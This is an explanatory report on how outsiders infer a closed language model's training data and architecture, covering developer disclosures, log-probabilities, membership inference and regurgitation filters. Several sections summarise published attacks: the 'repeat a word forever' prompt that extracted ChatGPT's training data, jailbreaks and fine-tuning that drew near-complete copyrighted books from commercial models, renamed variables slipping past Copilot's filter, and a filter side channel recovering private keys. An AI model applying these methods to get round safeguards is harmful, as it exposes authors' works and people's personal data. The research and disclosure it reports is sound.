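# Developer measures that make it harder to infer a model's training from its outputs

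## What can an outsider learn about a model's training from its outputs?

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. It does this using its weights, which are billions of numbers that its developer set during training. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest models but keep the weights, the code and the training data private. Customers of these closed models have black-box access: they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's internals.

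People outside a company may want to know how its model was trained. A novelist may suspect that the training data included her books. A developer may suspect that a competitor trained on its model's answers. A safety evaluator who sees a good test score needs to know whether the training data included the test questions or close copies of them, a problem known as contamination. These outsiders have to rely on the model's outputs and what the developer publishes, and developers limit both.

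### Pretraining and post-training

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer runs the model on an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights so that it gives a higher probability to each next word in the text. The model learns grammar and facts this way, and memorizes some passages word for word. The pretrained model is good at continuing text but is a poor assistant, and may well follow a question with more questions, for example.

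Post-training turns the model into a product. Developers train the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. When the scores come from people's preferences between answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the example answers come from other models, which may belong to the same company or to a rival. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

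Outsiders can't easily tell which stage of training produced a given behaviour. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared GPT-4's performance on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF, found it equal on average, and concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. This comparison requires a copy of the model from before post-training, which customers of a closed model don't normally get.

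### Three things outsiders try to infer

The questions people ask about training fall into three groups, and evidence for one is often useless for the others.

- **Which texts the developer used.** Was this novel, this newspaper archive or this set of test questions in the data?
- **How the developer post-trained the model.** What behaviour did it reward, and did it train on another model's outputs?
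- **The architecture.** How large is the network, and how is it built? One such fact is the hidden dimension, or width: how many numbers the model uses internally to represent its state at each point in the text.

If a model recites a page of a novel, that is good evidence that the page, or a copy of it on some website, was in the training data, but it is no evidence about the model's width (its hidden dimension). In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used query results alone to work out that two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They learned nothing about the text either model was trained on. So a developer that blocks recitation has not hidden the architecture, and hiding the architecture may not prevent recitation.

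### What developers publish about training

Outsiders have to infer details of a model's training because developers don't publish them all. The standard example is the GPT-4 report, in which OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a Transformer (the usual network design for language models), that it was pretrained on a mix of public and licensed data, and that RLHF followed. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing competition and safety. Google likewise withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2, as Carlini and colleagues point out. A Stanford scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index's *OpenAI* (2024), scores GPT-4 zero for disclosure of data size, though a figure to one significant digit would have met the standard.

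The footnotes of the GPT-4 report disclose some details of the model's training data. Parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of test tasks, got into the training set by accident, and OpenAI put some practice problems from GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics questions, into the pretraining mix. An outsider would have struggled to establish either fact from the model's outputs.

Current system cards, the safety documents that developers release with a model, give little more information, and one gives less about training data than its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), from March, lists public internet data, data from partner companies, and material that users, human trainers and researchers supplied. The corresponding section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has one sentence on data, which says that the datasets were diverse and that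 OpenAI filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The paragraph on reinforcement learning is identical in both cards, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI trained the two models differently. Anthropic (2026), on its Transparency Hub, describes the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a "proprietary mix" of public information, public and private datasets and other sources, including synthetic data from other, unnamed models. By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promises more information than earlier cards did, including on the training dataset.

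Fuller accounts now appear in a separate document, the summary of training content that Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish on an official template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summary is meant to let people exercise their rights, including those under copyright and data protection law.

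OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is much more informative than the system card's one sentence. It puts the text data at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the top bracket on the form. It lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source, and confirms that OpenAI may train on conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings. It also dates OpenAI's own web crawling from about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded in December 2015, without explaining the discrepancy.

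The summary isn't detailed enough for anyone asking about a particular text. Where the form calls for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 (2026) is just as general about what its crawlers collected. This seems to be the norm. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls, and that most of those using Common Crawl left out which version. The group's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, and lists another 46 models for which the group thinks the law requires a summary but could find none. The group grades GPT-6 Astra's summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. The template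 itself doesn't force vagueness, since one summary, from the small French company Pleias, earns an A+ on both, and the Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus model earns an A and an A+.

OpenAI discloses that it generated synthetic data for post-training with its own GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and with "specialized internal and third-party models". It does not say whose third-party models it used. The form has no field for the model's parameter count or width, and the summary gives neither.

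### Access through a chat product or an API

The public usually uses closed models through chat products such as ChatGPT, where the company adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't normally see), filters, and sometimes web search. Programmers use an API, which lets their own software send text to the model and receive its output. An API usually gives them more control and comes with fewer of these additions.

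The behavior an outsider observes depends on how they access the model. Anthropic tested how often Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view on political topics. It did so in 41.4% of cases through the API with no added instructions, and in 60.2% on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed. Someone who had tested only the website could easily have attributed the whole 60.2% to training.

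An API's prices and usage limits also restrict how much an outsider can observe. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of its developer documentation, a million input tokens cost $10 and a million output tokens $50, and customers in the lowest listed tier may send 5,000 requests a minute. Customers can't fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). The same page gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, while OpenAI's EU summary lists some data collection as late as 6 August. These dates can both be right, because a company can keep collecting post-training data after the cutoff for general knowledge. A user who tested the model on recent news and correctly found that its knowledge ended in April would therefore be wrong to conclude that its training included no later data.

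### From logits to log-probabilities

An API can return log-probabilities as well as text. At each step, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, according to Carlini and colleagues. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability.

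Take a model with a vocabulary of just three tokens and the input "The cat sat on the":

| Next token | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| mat | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.844 | −0.17 |
| sofa | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.114 | −2.17 |
| roof | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.042 | −3.17 |

The middle column adds up to 64.71, and 54.60 divided by 64.71 is 0.844. Each log-probability is the token's logit minus the same constant, 4.17, so the gaps between tokens don't change, and "mat" leads "sofa" by 2.0 in both columns. An interface that returned the log-probability of every token would therefore reveal all the logits except for that one constant.

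An interface that returns only text still reveals information about token probabilities, but estimating them takes many queries. If the interface picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and "roof" has a probability of 4%, a user who sends the same input 100 times will see "roof" about four times. That gives her a rough estimate of the probability, which a log-probability would have given her exactly in one query. How hard it is to estimate probabilities this way depends on how many queries the developer allows.

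Some interfaces also offer logit bias, which lets users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens before softmax. Adding 3 to the logit of "roof" brings it level with "mat", and each then has a probability of about 0.47. Developers offer the setting so that customers can encourage or ban particular words. When an interface reports only the few most likely tokens, users can also use logit bias to make an unlikely token appear among them. Carlini and colleagues used this to infer the width of OpenAI's models.

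### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

Memorization means that a model's weights encode specific training text in a way that someone could recover. Extraction means getting the model to output that text verbatim or nearly so. A successful extraction proves memorization, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence against it, because a different prompt might have worked.

In membership inference, an outsider who already has a text tries to determine whether it was in the training data. The model need not be able to recite the text. Training raises the probability of the texts it includes, so a simple test averages the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the passage's tokens and classifies the passage as training data if the average is above some threshold. This test can wrongly flag clichés and boilerplate, which get high probabilities whether or not that particular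 copy was in the data.

Two rates describe how well such a test works. The true positive rate is the share of training texts that the test correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other texts that it flags by mistake. A test that flags 600 of 1,000 training texts and 50 of 1,000 others has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%. If someone runs it on 10,000 documents of which only 100 were in the training data, it will flag about 60 of those 100 and about 495 of the other 9,900, so roughly eight out of nine flags will be wrong. For a claim about one particular book, the true positive rate matters only if the false positive rate is very low.

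Outsiders also can't measure either rate directly for a closed model, because they have no list of what was in its training data.

### Four measures, and why developers take them

Developers have several ways of limiting what the outputs give away.

- **Regurgitation filters** stop a system from outputting text copied from its training data or from a protected list, mainly for the sake of copyright and privacy.
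- **Limits on log-probabilities and logit bias** cut back the numbers that an interface returns or lets users alter; Carlini and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response to their attack, which makes this a security measure and, since it protects commercial secrets, a competitive one.
- **Identity training** teaches a model a fixed answer about its name and maker, so that customers hear the right company's name.
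- **Rate limits and account controls** cap how much one user can query; in OpenAI's *Rate limits*, another documentation page, the reasons are protection against misuse, such as a flood of requests meant to overload the service, and fair access for everyone.

Each measure affects different inferences. A regurgitation filter makes it harder to show which texts a developer used, but does not affect log-probabilities. Limits on log-probabilities make it harder to infer the architecture and weaken the simplest membership tests, but the model can still output a memorized page as plain text. Identity training removes one clue to distillation, a model giving another company's name as its own, but does not change the rest of the model's behaviour. Rate limits hinder all inferences that need many queries and hardly affect those that need only a few.

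Only some of these measures are meant to keep information secret. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the attack to hide facts about their models. Rate limits would make sense even for a company with no secrets, because servers have finite capacity, and their effect on researchers is a by-product. A developer can install a regurgitation filter purely to stop its product from reproducing other people's books, as their authors would want, but the same filter removes the evidence with which an author could most easily show that the developer had used her book.

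## Do filters on memorized text stop people from recovering it?

Filters stop people who ask for memorized text directly, but they do much less against people who persist. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) got long extracts from copyrighted books out of three large models that refuse direct requests for them.

To suppress recitation, a developer can reward the model during post-training for declining requests to recite memorized text. The developer can also run separate software that compares the model's output with a store of protected text and blocks or alters anything that matches. Companies often use both, and may add instructions in the system prompt and checks on what users type. None of these measures deletes text from the weights. Refusal training makes the model less likely to start reciting, and an output filter intercepts recitation after it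 starts.

Copyright law gives developers a strong reason to install such safeguards. As Liu and colleagues recount, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and AI companies have since cited their safeguards to defend themselves against infringement claims. The Copyright Office's view is that the amount of copying may count less against a developer whose guardrails work. In a case that the music-rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a German court found that both the memorized text inside a model and the text it recites can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal when Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues described it in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). Under that ruling, the copy in the weights could infringe even if a perfect output filter kept every customer from seeing it.

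### Memorization-free decoding, step by step

The simplest output filter waits until the model has finished its answer, then discards the answer if it appears in the training data. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes two weaknesses of this approach. If the model assigns very high probability to a memorized passage, it will produce the same passage on every retry, and the user gets nothing. If an answer starts with memorized text and then diverges from it, the answer as a whole doesn't match anything in the training data, so the filter lets the copied opening through.

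They built a stricter filter, which they call MemFree (memorization-free) decoding and which works on one token at a time. Beforehand, the developer goes through the training data and stores the runs of a fixed number of tokens that occur in it. The researchers used runs of ten. Then, while the model is writing:

1. The model computes a probability for every possible next token and proposes one.
2. The filter joins this candidate to the nine tokens before it and looks up the resulting run of ten.
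3. If the run is not in the store, the candidate stands.
4. If the run is in the store, the filter sets the candidate's probability to zero, and the model chooses again from the remaining tokens.

The filter has to look up only the run that ends in the candidate, because it has already checked all the earlier ones.

For example, a filter might check runs of four words instead of ten tokens, and its store might include the sentence from the American Declaration of Independence that begins "We hold these truths to be self-evident, that all men are created equal". After writing "We hold these", the model gives "truths" a probability of 0.90 and "facts" 0.04. The filter removes "truths" because "We hold these truths" is in the store. The remaining probabilities, which total 0.10, are then rescaled to add up to 1. This raises "facts" from 0.04 to 0.40, and the model may well choose it. The filter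 accepts "to" as the next word because "hold these facts to" isn't in the Declaration. It accepts "be" and "self-evident" for the same reason, and removes nothing more until "that", which would complete the stored run "to be self-evident that". By then the model has written "We hold these facts to be self-evident", which anyone would recognize even though it contains no forbidden run.

Storing the runs is difficult because training datasets are huge and the filter has to check the store at every token. Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a compact structure that records which items have been added without keeping the items themselves. It is a long row of bits that all start at zero. To add a run, the software puts it through several hash functions, each of which converts the run into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To look up a run, it computes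 the positions again. If any of those bits is still zero, the run was never added. If they are all one, the run is probably in the store, although other runs may together have set the same bits. The filter therefore never misses a stored run, but it occasionally blocks one that was never added.

For the Pile, a public dataset of about 800 gigabytes, a Bloom filter of all ten-token runs took up 40.5 gigabytes. Leaving out runs that occur only once cut this to 1.6 gigabytes, apparently with little loss of protection, because models mostly memorize text that is repeated in their training data. The experiments used a filter containing only runs that occurred at least ten times. This weakens the guarantee, since the filter omits passages that appear in the data only once or twice. Run length is also a compromise, because short runs would block common phrases and long ones would let memorized passages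 through.

### Altered copies

Ippolito and colleagues tested the filter on four GPT-Neo models, which are open models trained on the Pile. They gave each model 50 tokens of a training passage and compared its next 50 tokens with the real continuation using BLEU, a measure of textual overlap that gives identical texts a score of 1. Larger models reproduced the passages more closely without the filter, but with it the average score stayed at about 0.6 for every model size. The filter reduced copying, but some outputs were still close to the original because it had changed only about one token in ten. Many of these outputs were lists of numbers. In others, the model misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or wrote "&" instead of "and", and then continued with the memorized text.

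The researchers tested a filter in a commercial product, GitHub's programming assistant Copilot. Users could choose to block suggestions that matched public code, and the filter acted on overlaps of about 150 characters. GitHub had not published its exact method. The researchers asked for a well-known function from the video game Quake that quickly calculates one divided by the square root of a number. Copilot did not finish the function when given its original first lines. When the researchers translated the variable names into French, Copilot supplied the rest of the function with French names. The filter also missed some copies when the prompts were unaltered. Given ordinary passages that occur many times in the Pile, Copilot sometimes continued them with a misspelling, a changed capital or different spacing, and the filter didn't catch them.

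Exact matching also leads researchers to underestimate memorization. When Ippolito and colleagues counted close copies as well as exact ones in models without a filter, they found up to twice as many memorized passages. They warn that their threshold for a close copy, a BLEU score above 0.75, is rough, and that a person might not consider all of these passages copies. Close copies are still useful to someone comparing a model's output with her own book, because an exact-match filter can remove every exact copy and leave the close ones.

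### ChatGPT in 2023

Refusal training can make a model look as if it has memorized almost nothing. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed this with gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they assembled nine terabytes of public web text as a stand-in and counted an output as memorized if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with that text. They chose 50 after finding that newly written news articles, apart from quotations, shared at most 25 consecutive tokens with an older dataset, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

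The researchers first prompted the chat model to continue random snippets of web text. Of the 50 million tokens it produced, 0.02% belonged to memorized passages. The figure was 0.85%, more than forty times as high, for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a presumably comparable OpenAI model without the chat format. Someone who tested only the chat model this way would have concluded that OpenAI had almost stopped it from reproducing memorized text.

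The researchers then found that when asked to repeat a single word forever, the chat model eventually broke off and produced unrelated text, some of it straight from its training data. This prompt made it emit memorized text about 150 times as often as before. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorized details such as email addresses and phone numbers. These counts are minimums, since the researchers could recognize only text that was also in their nine terabytes. They extrapolated that a bigger budget might yield about a gigabyte of training text, but they had far too little data from ChatGPT for a reliable estimate.

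The researchers reported the attack to OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published it in November, after the customary 90 days. By then OpenAI was blocking prompts that repeated a single token, according to *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), a report by two Dropbox security engineers. The engineers found a gap in the block and reported it in January 2024, and OpenAI confirmed the problem and extended the filter within days. ChatGPT also began to flag requests to repeat a word forever as violations of its rules, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service*. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* noted that the written terms prohibited only automated extraction of data, not requests to repeat words. Both the block and the warning acted on what users typed, so they blocked one way to recover the memorized text but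 did not remove it from the model.

### Whole books from four commercial models

The passages from ChatGPT were short and arbitrary. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether someone with black-box access could recover long passages from a particular book. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried thirteen books on four commercial models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. All the books except *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* were in copyright in the United States.

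The researchers took a book's opening, usually a sentence or two, gave the model the first part and asked it to continue the text exactly. If its answer reproduced at least 60% of the rest of the opening in one unbroken stretch, they kept asking for more until the model refused, signalled the end of the book or used up the budget. They supplied no further text from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without further measures, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers applied a published jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals.

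The control was a fourteenth book, Gareth Brown's novel *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, which was released digitally on 31 July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. Every model failed at the first step, as one would expect if the method recovers memorized text rather than leading a model to the right words.

The researchers measured success by near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in long, almost exact passages. Their software first finds every stretch of words that the book and the output share, in the same order. It joins stretches separated by no more than two words and discards any still shorter than 20 words. Then it joins the remaining stretches across gaps of up to ten words, provided that they line up in both texts, and discards any under 100 words. Near-verbatim recall is the number of matching words left, divided by the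 number of words in the book.

Suppose a model reproduces 60 words of a novel exactly, gets the next three wrong and then reproduces another 50. Both stretches survive the 20-word cut, the second round joins them, and the measure counts 110 words. If the model had reproduced 90 words exactly and then diverged from the text, it would have scored zero. The measure therefore misses a good deal of real copying, including passages that come out in the wrong order, but what it does count is very unlikely to be coincidence.

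The first Harry Potter book gave these results. The costs cover only the repeated requests to continue.

| Model | Jailbreak needed | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage (words) | Cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Even the 4.0% for GPT-4.1 amounts to about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter. The model refused to continue past the end of that chapter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*.

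These are the most striking results, but most runs recovered 10% of the book or less. The choice of books also favoured success, because the researchers mainly picked titles that an earlier study had found Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, to have memorized heavily. An obscure novel would probably be harder to extract. The figures also can't be used to rank the four models, because Ahmed and colleagues adjusted settings such as answer length separately for each model to extract the most text, and mostly report the best single run. They say they aren't claiming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet memorizes more than the others or that GPT-4.1 is safer.

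The researchers notified all four companies on 9 September 2025. When they checked again 90 days later, the method still worked on some of the systems.

### Fine-tuning brings the text back

Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, and this undoes much of the refusal training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, which is roughly what a commercial writing assistant might do. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books that the fine-tuning had not included. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of the words of some of these books, including unbroken passages of more than 460 words. Even models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text from books by more than 30 other writers.

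Their percentages are not comparable with those of Ahmed and colleagues. Liu and colleagues took 100 samples for each passage and counted a word of the book as recovered if any sample contained it within a matching run of at least five words, after removing phrases that the summary had given away. Five-word matches happen by chance, so the controls matter a lot:

| Comparison | Average share of the book covered |
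|---|---:|
| One book against an unrelated book | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuned models' output for one book, against an unrelated book | 11.1% |
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning, 81 books | 7.4% |
| Three models fine-tuned on the same author's other books, 30 books | 35.2% |
| Three models fine-tuned on Murakami, 51 books by others | 48.5% |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored no higher than chance, and its longest match was 26 words. Afterwards its average scores were far above chance, but they included many short matches. In the Murakami experiment, runs of five to nine words made up 76.6% of the text covered by matches, and runs of 50 words or more made up only 5.6%. Long matches were concentrated in a few famous books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

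Liu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had taught the models to write like novelists, and whether the summaries carried too much of the wording. When they repeated the fine-tuning with machine-written stories in place of real novels, coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* barely rose, and the models recited almost no long passages. With Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and were almost certainly in the pretraining data, the results matched those from Murakami. So practice at expanding summaries wasn't enough, and the fine-tuning seems to have needed text of a kind that was in the pretraining data. How closely a summary resembled its passage had almost no bearing on how much the model recited, with no correlation above 0.09.

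The most direct evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published its weights from before and after post-training. The pretrained version reproduced up to 92.0% of a book by the five-word measure, with passages as long as 2,680 words. The assistant version reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5%. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the assistant version on Murakami's novels, the figure rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The model can't have learned the text of other people's books from those novels, so the text must already have been in its weights.

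An output filter runs outside the model, so fine-tuning does not turn it off. Google's filter blocked some of the fine-tuned Gemini's answers and lowered its scores, but it also revealed some information about the books it protects. If a developer declines to offer fine-tuning, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra, outsiders can't use this method. Both studies used older models, so their recall figures are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Sonnet 5.5.

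### What a refusal shows

A model may refuse to continue a text that it has memorized. In Ahmed and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the book's first chapter, and someone might have inferred that it had memorized only that chapter. The researchers then started afresh from the first sentence of each chapter and repeated requests that the model had refused. They recovered more text, partly because the model sometimes granted a request it had earlier refused. This more intensive method also gave the model more of the book to work from, but one sentence per chapter can't explain the passages that the model then produced.

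An author learns little from a model's refusal to recite her novel. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that she thinks the model is equally likely to have memorized the novel or not. Suppose also that a model that has memorized it refuses 95% of the time, and a model that hasn't always refuses. After one refusal, the probability that the model has memorized the novel falls from 50% to 0.95 divided by 1.95, or about 49%. A long, accurate recitation would have raised it close to 100%.

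A failure to extract text is also hard to interpret when the model hasn't refused. The first step failed on all four models for Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, one of the thirteen books, just as it did for the control novel. The control came out too late for any of the models to have trained on it, but *The Duchess War* dates from 2012 and is in Books3, a pirated collection of books that AI developers have used for training. The test would give the same result whether the models trained on the book without memorizing it, memorized it in a form that this method doesn't extract, or never trained on it.

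A successful extraction shows that the text was in the training data, but not how the developer got it. Liu and colleagues tried to find out by searching two public web datasets for the longest passages they had recovered. About 90% of the passages over 150 words had no exact match there, and 80 of their 81 books are in at least one of two pirated collections, Books3 and Library Genesis. They regard this as strong circumstantial evidence that some developers trained on complete pirated copies. But when they ignored differences in capitalization and punctuation, only about 13% of those passages were still missing from the web data, so the evidence is weaker than the 90% figure suggests.

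## Can a filter reveal the training data it is meant to hide?

A filter can reveal training data if an outsider knows what it compares the model's output with. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) starts from memorization-free decoding, the method described above that stops a model from writing any run of tokens found in its training data. A refusal proves almost nothing about training, but if a system with a perfect filter of this kind writes a particular run, that one output proves the run was not in the data.

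An author usually wants to prove the opposite, that her text was in the training data. This is harder because a model can fail to write a string either because the filter blocked it or because other words were more likely. The researchers describe two ways to tell these apart.

### From absence to presence

Some products let the user switch the filter off. The test then runs as follows:

1. With the filter off, the tester gives the model the beginning of the text and checks whether it continues correctly. If it doesn't, she tries again with a longer or shorter beginning.
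2. If the model never continues correctly, the test is inconclusive.
3. If it does, she switches the filter on and sends the same beginning again.
4. If the continuation stays the same, the text isn't on the filter's list. If it changes, the filter has blocked it, so the text is on the list.

The last step assumes that the model gives the same answer to the same input. If it picks its words partly at random, the tester has to repeat both halves of the test to rule out chance.

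When the filter is always on, an outsider can test whether it blocks a string by writing a prompt that makes the string almost inevitable. Suppose a filter blocks runs of five words, and she wants to know whether "Mary had a little lamb" is on its list. She sends the line twice in full and then a third time without its last word. Without a filter, practically any model would add "lamb". If the system does so, the line is not on the list, but if it writes "sheep" or stops, the line probably is. She can check the method with a line that is unlikely to be in anyone's data, such as "Mary had a little trombone". If the system completes that line, its failure with "lamb" is unlikely to come from trouble with repetition.

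The model doesn't need to have memorized the line, because the prompt supplies it. The test can therefore detect training text that no method could extract from the weights.

### Recovering private keys from a filter

The same test can recover text that the outsider doesn't have. If she knows how a document begins, she can try every token that might come next, keep the one the filter blocks, and repeat. Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on OpenSSH private keys, secret strings that people use to log in to other computers. Files containing these keys all start with the same header, so anyone can supply the beginning.

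The experiment was a simulation, although the paper's abstract describes the keys as part of the training set. The researchers built a Bloom filter containing every 20-token run in GPT-Neo's training data, then added 1,000 private keys to it. They did not train the models on these keys, so everything they recovered came from the filter.

The test classified more than 99.9% of next-token guesses correctly. But more than 10,000 tokens can come next in a key, so an error rate of 0.1% would still produce about ten false candidates at each step. The search can drop these because they soon lead to dead ends, where the filter blocks none of the possible next tokens. The researchers also saved queries by trying common tokens first.

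| Model | Keys recovered | Average number of queries |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 90.3% | 376,000 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 90.0% | 338,000 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 89.8% | 344,000 |

Model size made almost no difference, as one would expect if the information was in the filter. The number of queries is large but not prohibitive. At 5,000 requests a minute, 340,000 queries would take 68 minutes.

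### Copilot's October 2021 cutoff

The researchers also tried the test on Copilot, whose filter users can switch on and off. They sampled code changes from different dates in tqdm, a popular and frequently updated programming library. For each change, they tested whether Copilot would write the new code with the filter on. It did so for every change made after October 2021. They concluded that collection of Copilot's training data had probably ended that month, and noted that this matched the cutoff of other OpenAI models of the time, such as text-davinci-003.

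The results were less clear for changes made before October 2021, where the paper reports several false positives. Since the test was looking for absent code, this presumably means that Copilot wrote some older code with the filter on, which a perfect filter would have prevented. The researchers didn't know the filter's exact rules and suspected that it used approximate matching. Some passages may also have been too short to trigger it. A few such errors have little effect on a date estimated from many changes, but they could seriously mislead a programmer asking about one file.

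### What is on the filter's list?

The conclusion about Copilot also depends on whether the filter's list of code was the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues believed it was. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes the filter, introduced that June, only as blocking suggestions of 150 characters or more that match "public code". GitHub (2023) announced an updated filter that checks suggestions against an index of all public code on GitHub.com. According to its current documentation, GitHub refreshes this index every few months and leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere. GitHub also offers the checking service to makers of other AI tools, so models with different training data can share one index.

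Applied to the current filter, the test can go wrong in both directions:

| Code | In the training data? | In the index? | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, but deleted before GitHub built the index | Possibly | No | "Absent", perhaps wrongly |
| Hosted outside GitHub | Possibly | No | "Absent", perhaps wrongly |
| Published after training ended | No | Yes, after the next refresh | "Present", wrongly |

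The same experiment today would show roughly when GitHub last refreshed its index. The 2021 date is stronger evidence of when the training data ended. GitHub introduced the filter in June 2022, so a list ending in October 2021 was already about eight months old when the researchers could first have tested it. An index refreshed every few months would probably have ended later. The list was therefore likely a fixed snapshot, and the match with OpenAI's other models makes it plausible that the snapshot was the training data. This is still an inference, because GitHub had not published the filter's design.

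Even a list made from the training data may not support both conclusions. Ippolito and colleagues stored only runs that occurred at least ten times. If a model with such a filter outputs a run, we can infer only that the run was rare in the training data or absent from it.

A block by a Bloom filter is weaker evidence that a run is in the training data, because these filters sometimes block runs that the developer never added. Suppose a filter does this to 1% of such runs, and someone tests 1,000 runs of which ten are in the data. The filter will block those ten and about ten others, so about half of the blocked runs will be false positives. Testing several overlapping runs from one passage largely solves this. If the errors are independent, the chance that the filter wrongly blocks three given runs is one in a million. This doesn't help with stock phrases, which may be on the list because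 of another document.

A developer may also use a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to infringe copyright. Because it doesn't check the text against a list, it may block a newly written pastiche of a famous novelist and let through an obscure book that the model did train on. A block by a classifier is therefore much weaker evidence that a text was in the training data than an exact match is.

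### Gemini's recitation signal

Google's Gemini API returns each answer with a finish reason, a code for why the model stopped. The code RECITATION means that a filter of this kind stopped the answer, so a tester doesn't have to guess why a word is missing. She can't switch the filter off, however. Google's reference page, *Generating content*, lists the categories whose blocking customers can adjust, such as hate speech and harassment, and recitation is not among them.

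Google's documentation doesn't make clear what the filter compares answers with. The reference page defines RECITATION only as content "flagged for recitation reasons", but it says that a separate field for citations may list passages recited from copyrighted material in the model's training data. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* says that the output "may resemble certain data", and an older reference page from Google Cloud uses the phrase "unauthorized citations". None of these descriptions specifies how long a match must be or whether it must be exact.

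Users' complaints on Google's developer forum give some idea of how the signal behaves. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, Halas reports that he was using Gemini to translate his own web pages and that every citation he got back linked to his own site. If the reference page is accurate, those citations meant that his site was in the training data, but a comparison with a search index of the web could have produced the same links.

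Martin_Phee writes in *RECITATION just started out the blue* that he was processing public documents from the US Food and Drug Administration when the API began to stop his answers and cite a patent application he wasn't using. The patent application may share some wording with those documents. A citation can therefore identify a matching text without showing where the model or the user got the words.

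Other users report the signal on text they had supplied themselves. In *finishReason*, a developer says it stopped a legal assistant that summarizes its customers' own contracts, leases and police reports. A contributor to *No response due to RECITATION finishReason* found that long strings of "na na na" in audio transcripts seemed to trigger it. The signal is not evidence that the model has memorized words when those words are in the user's input.

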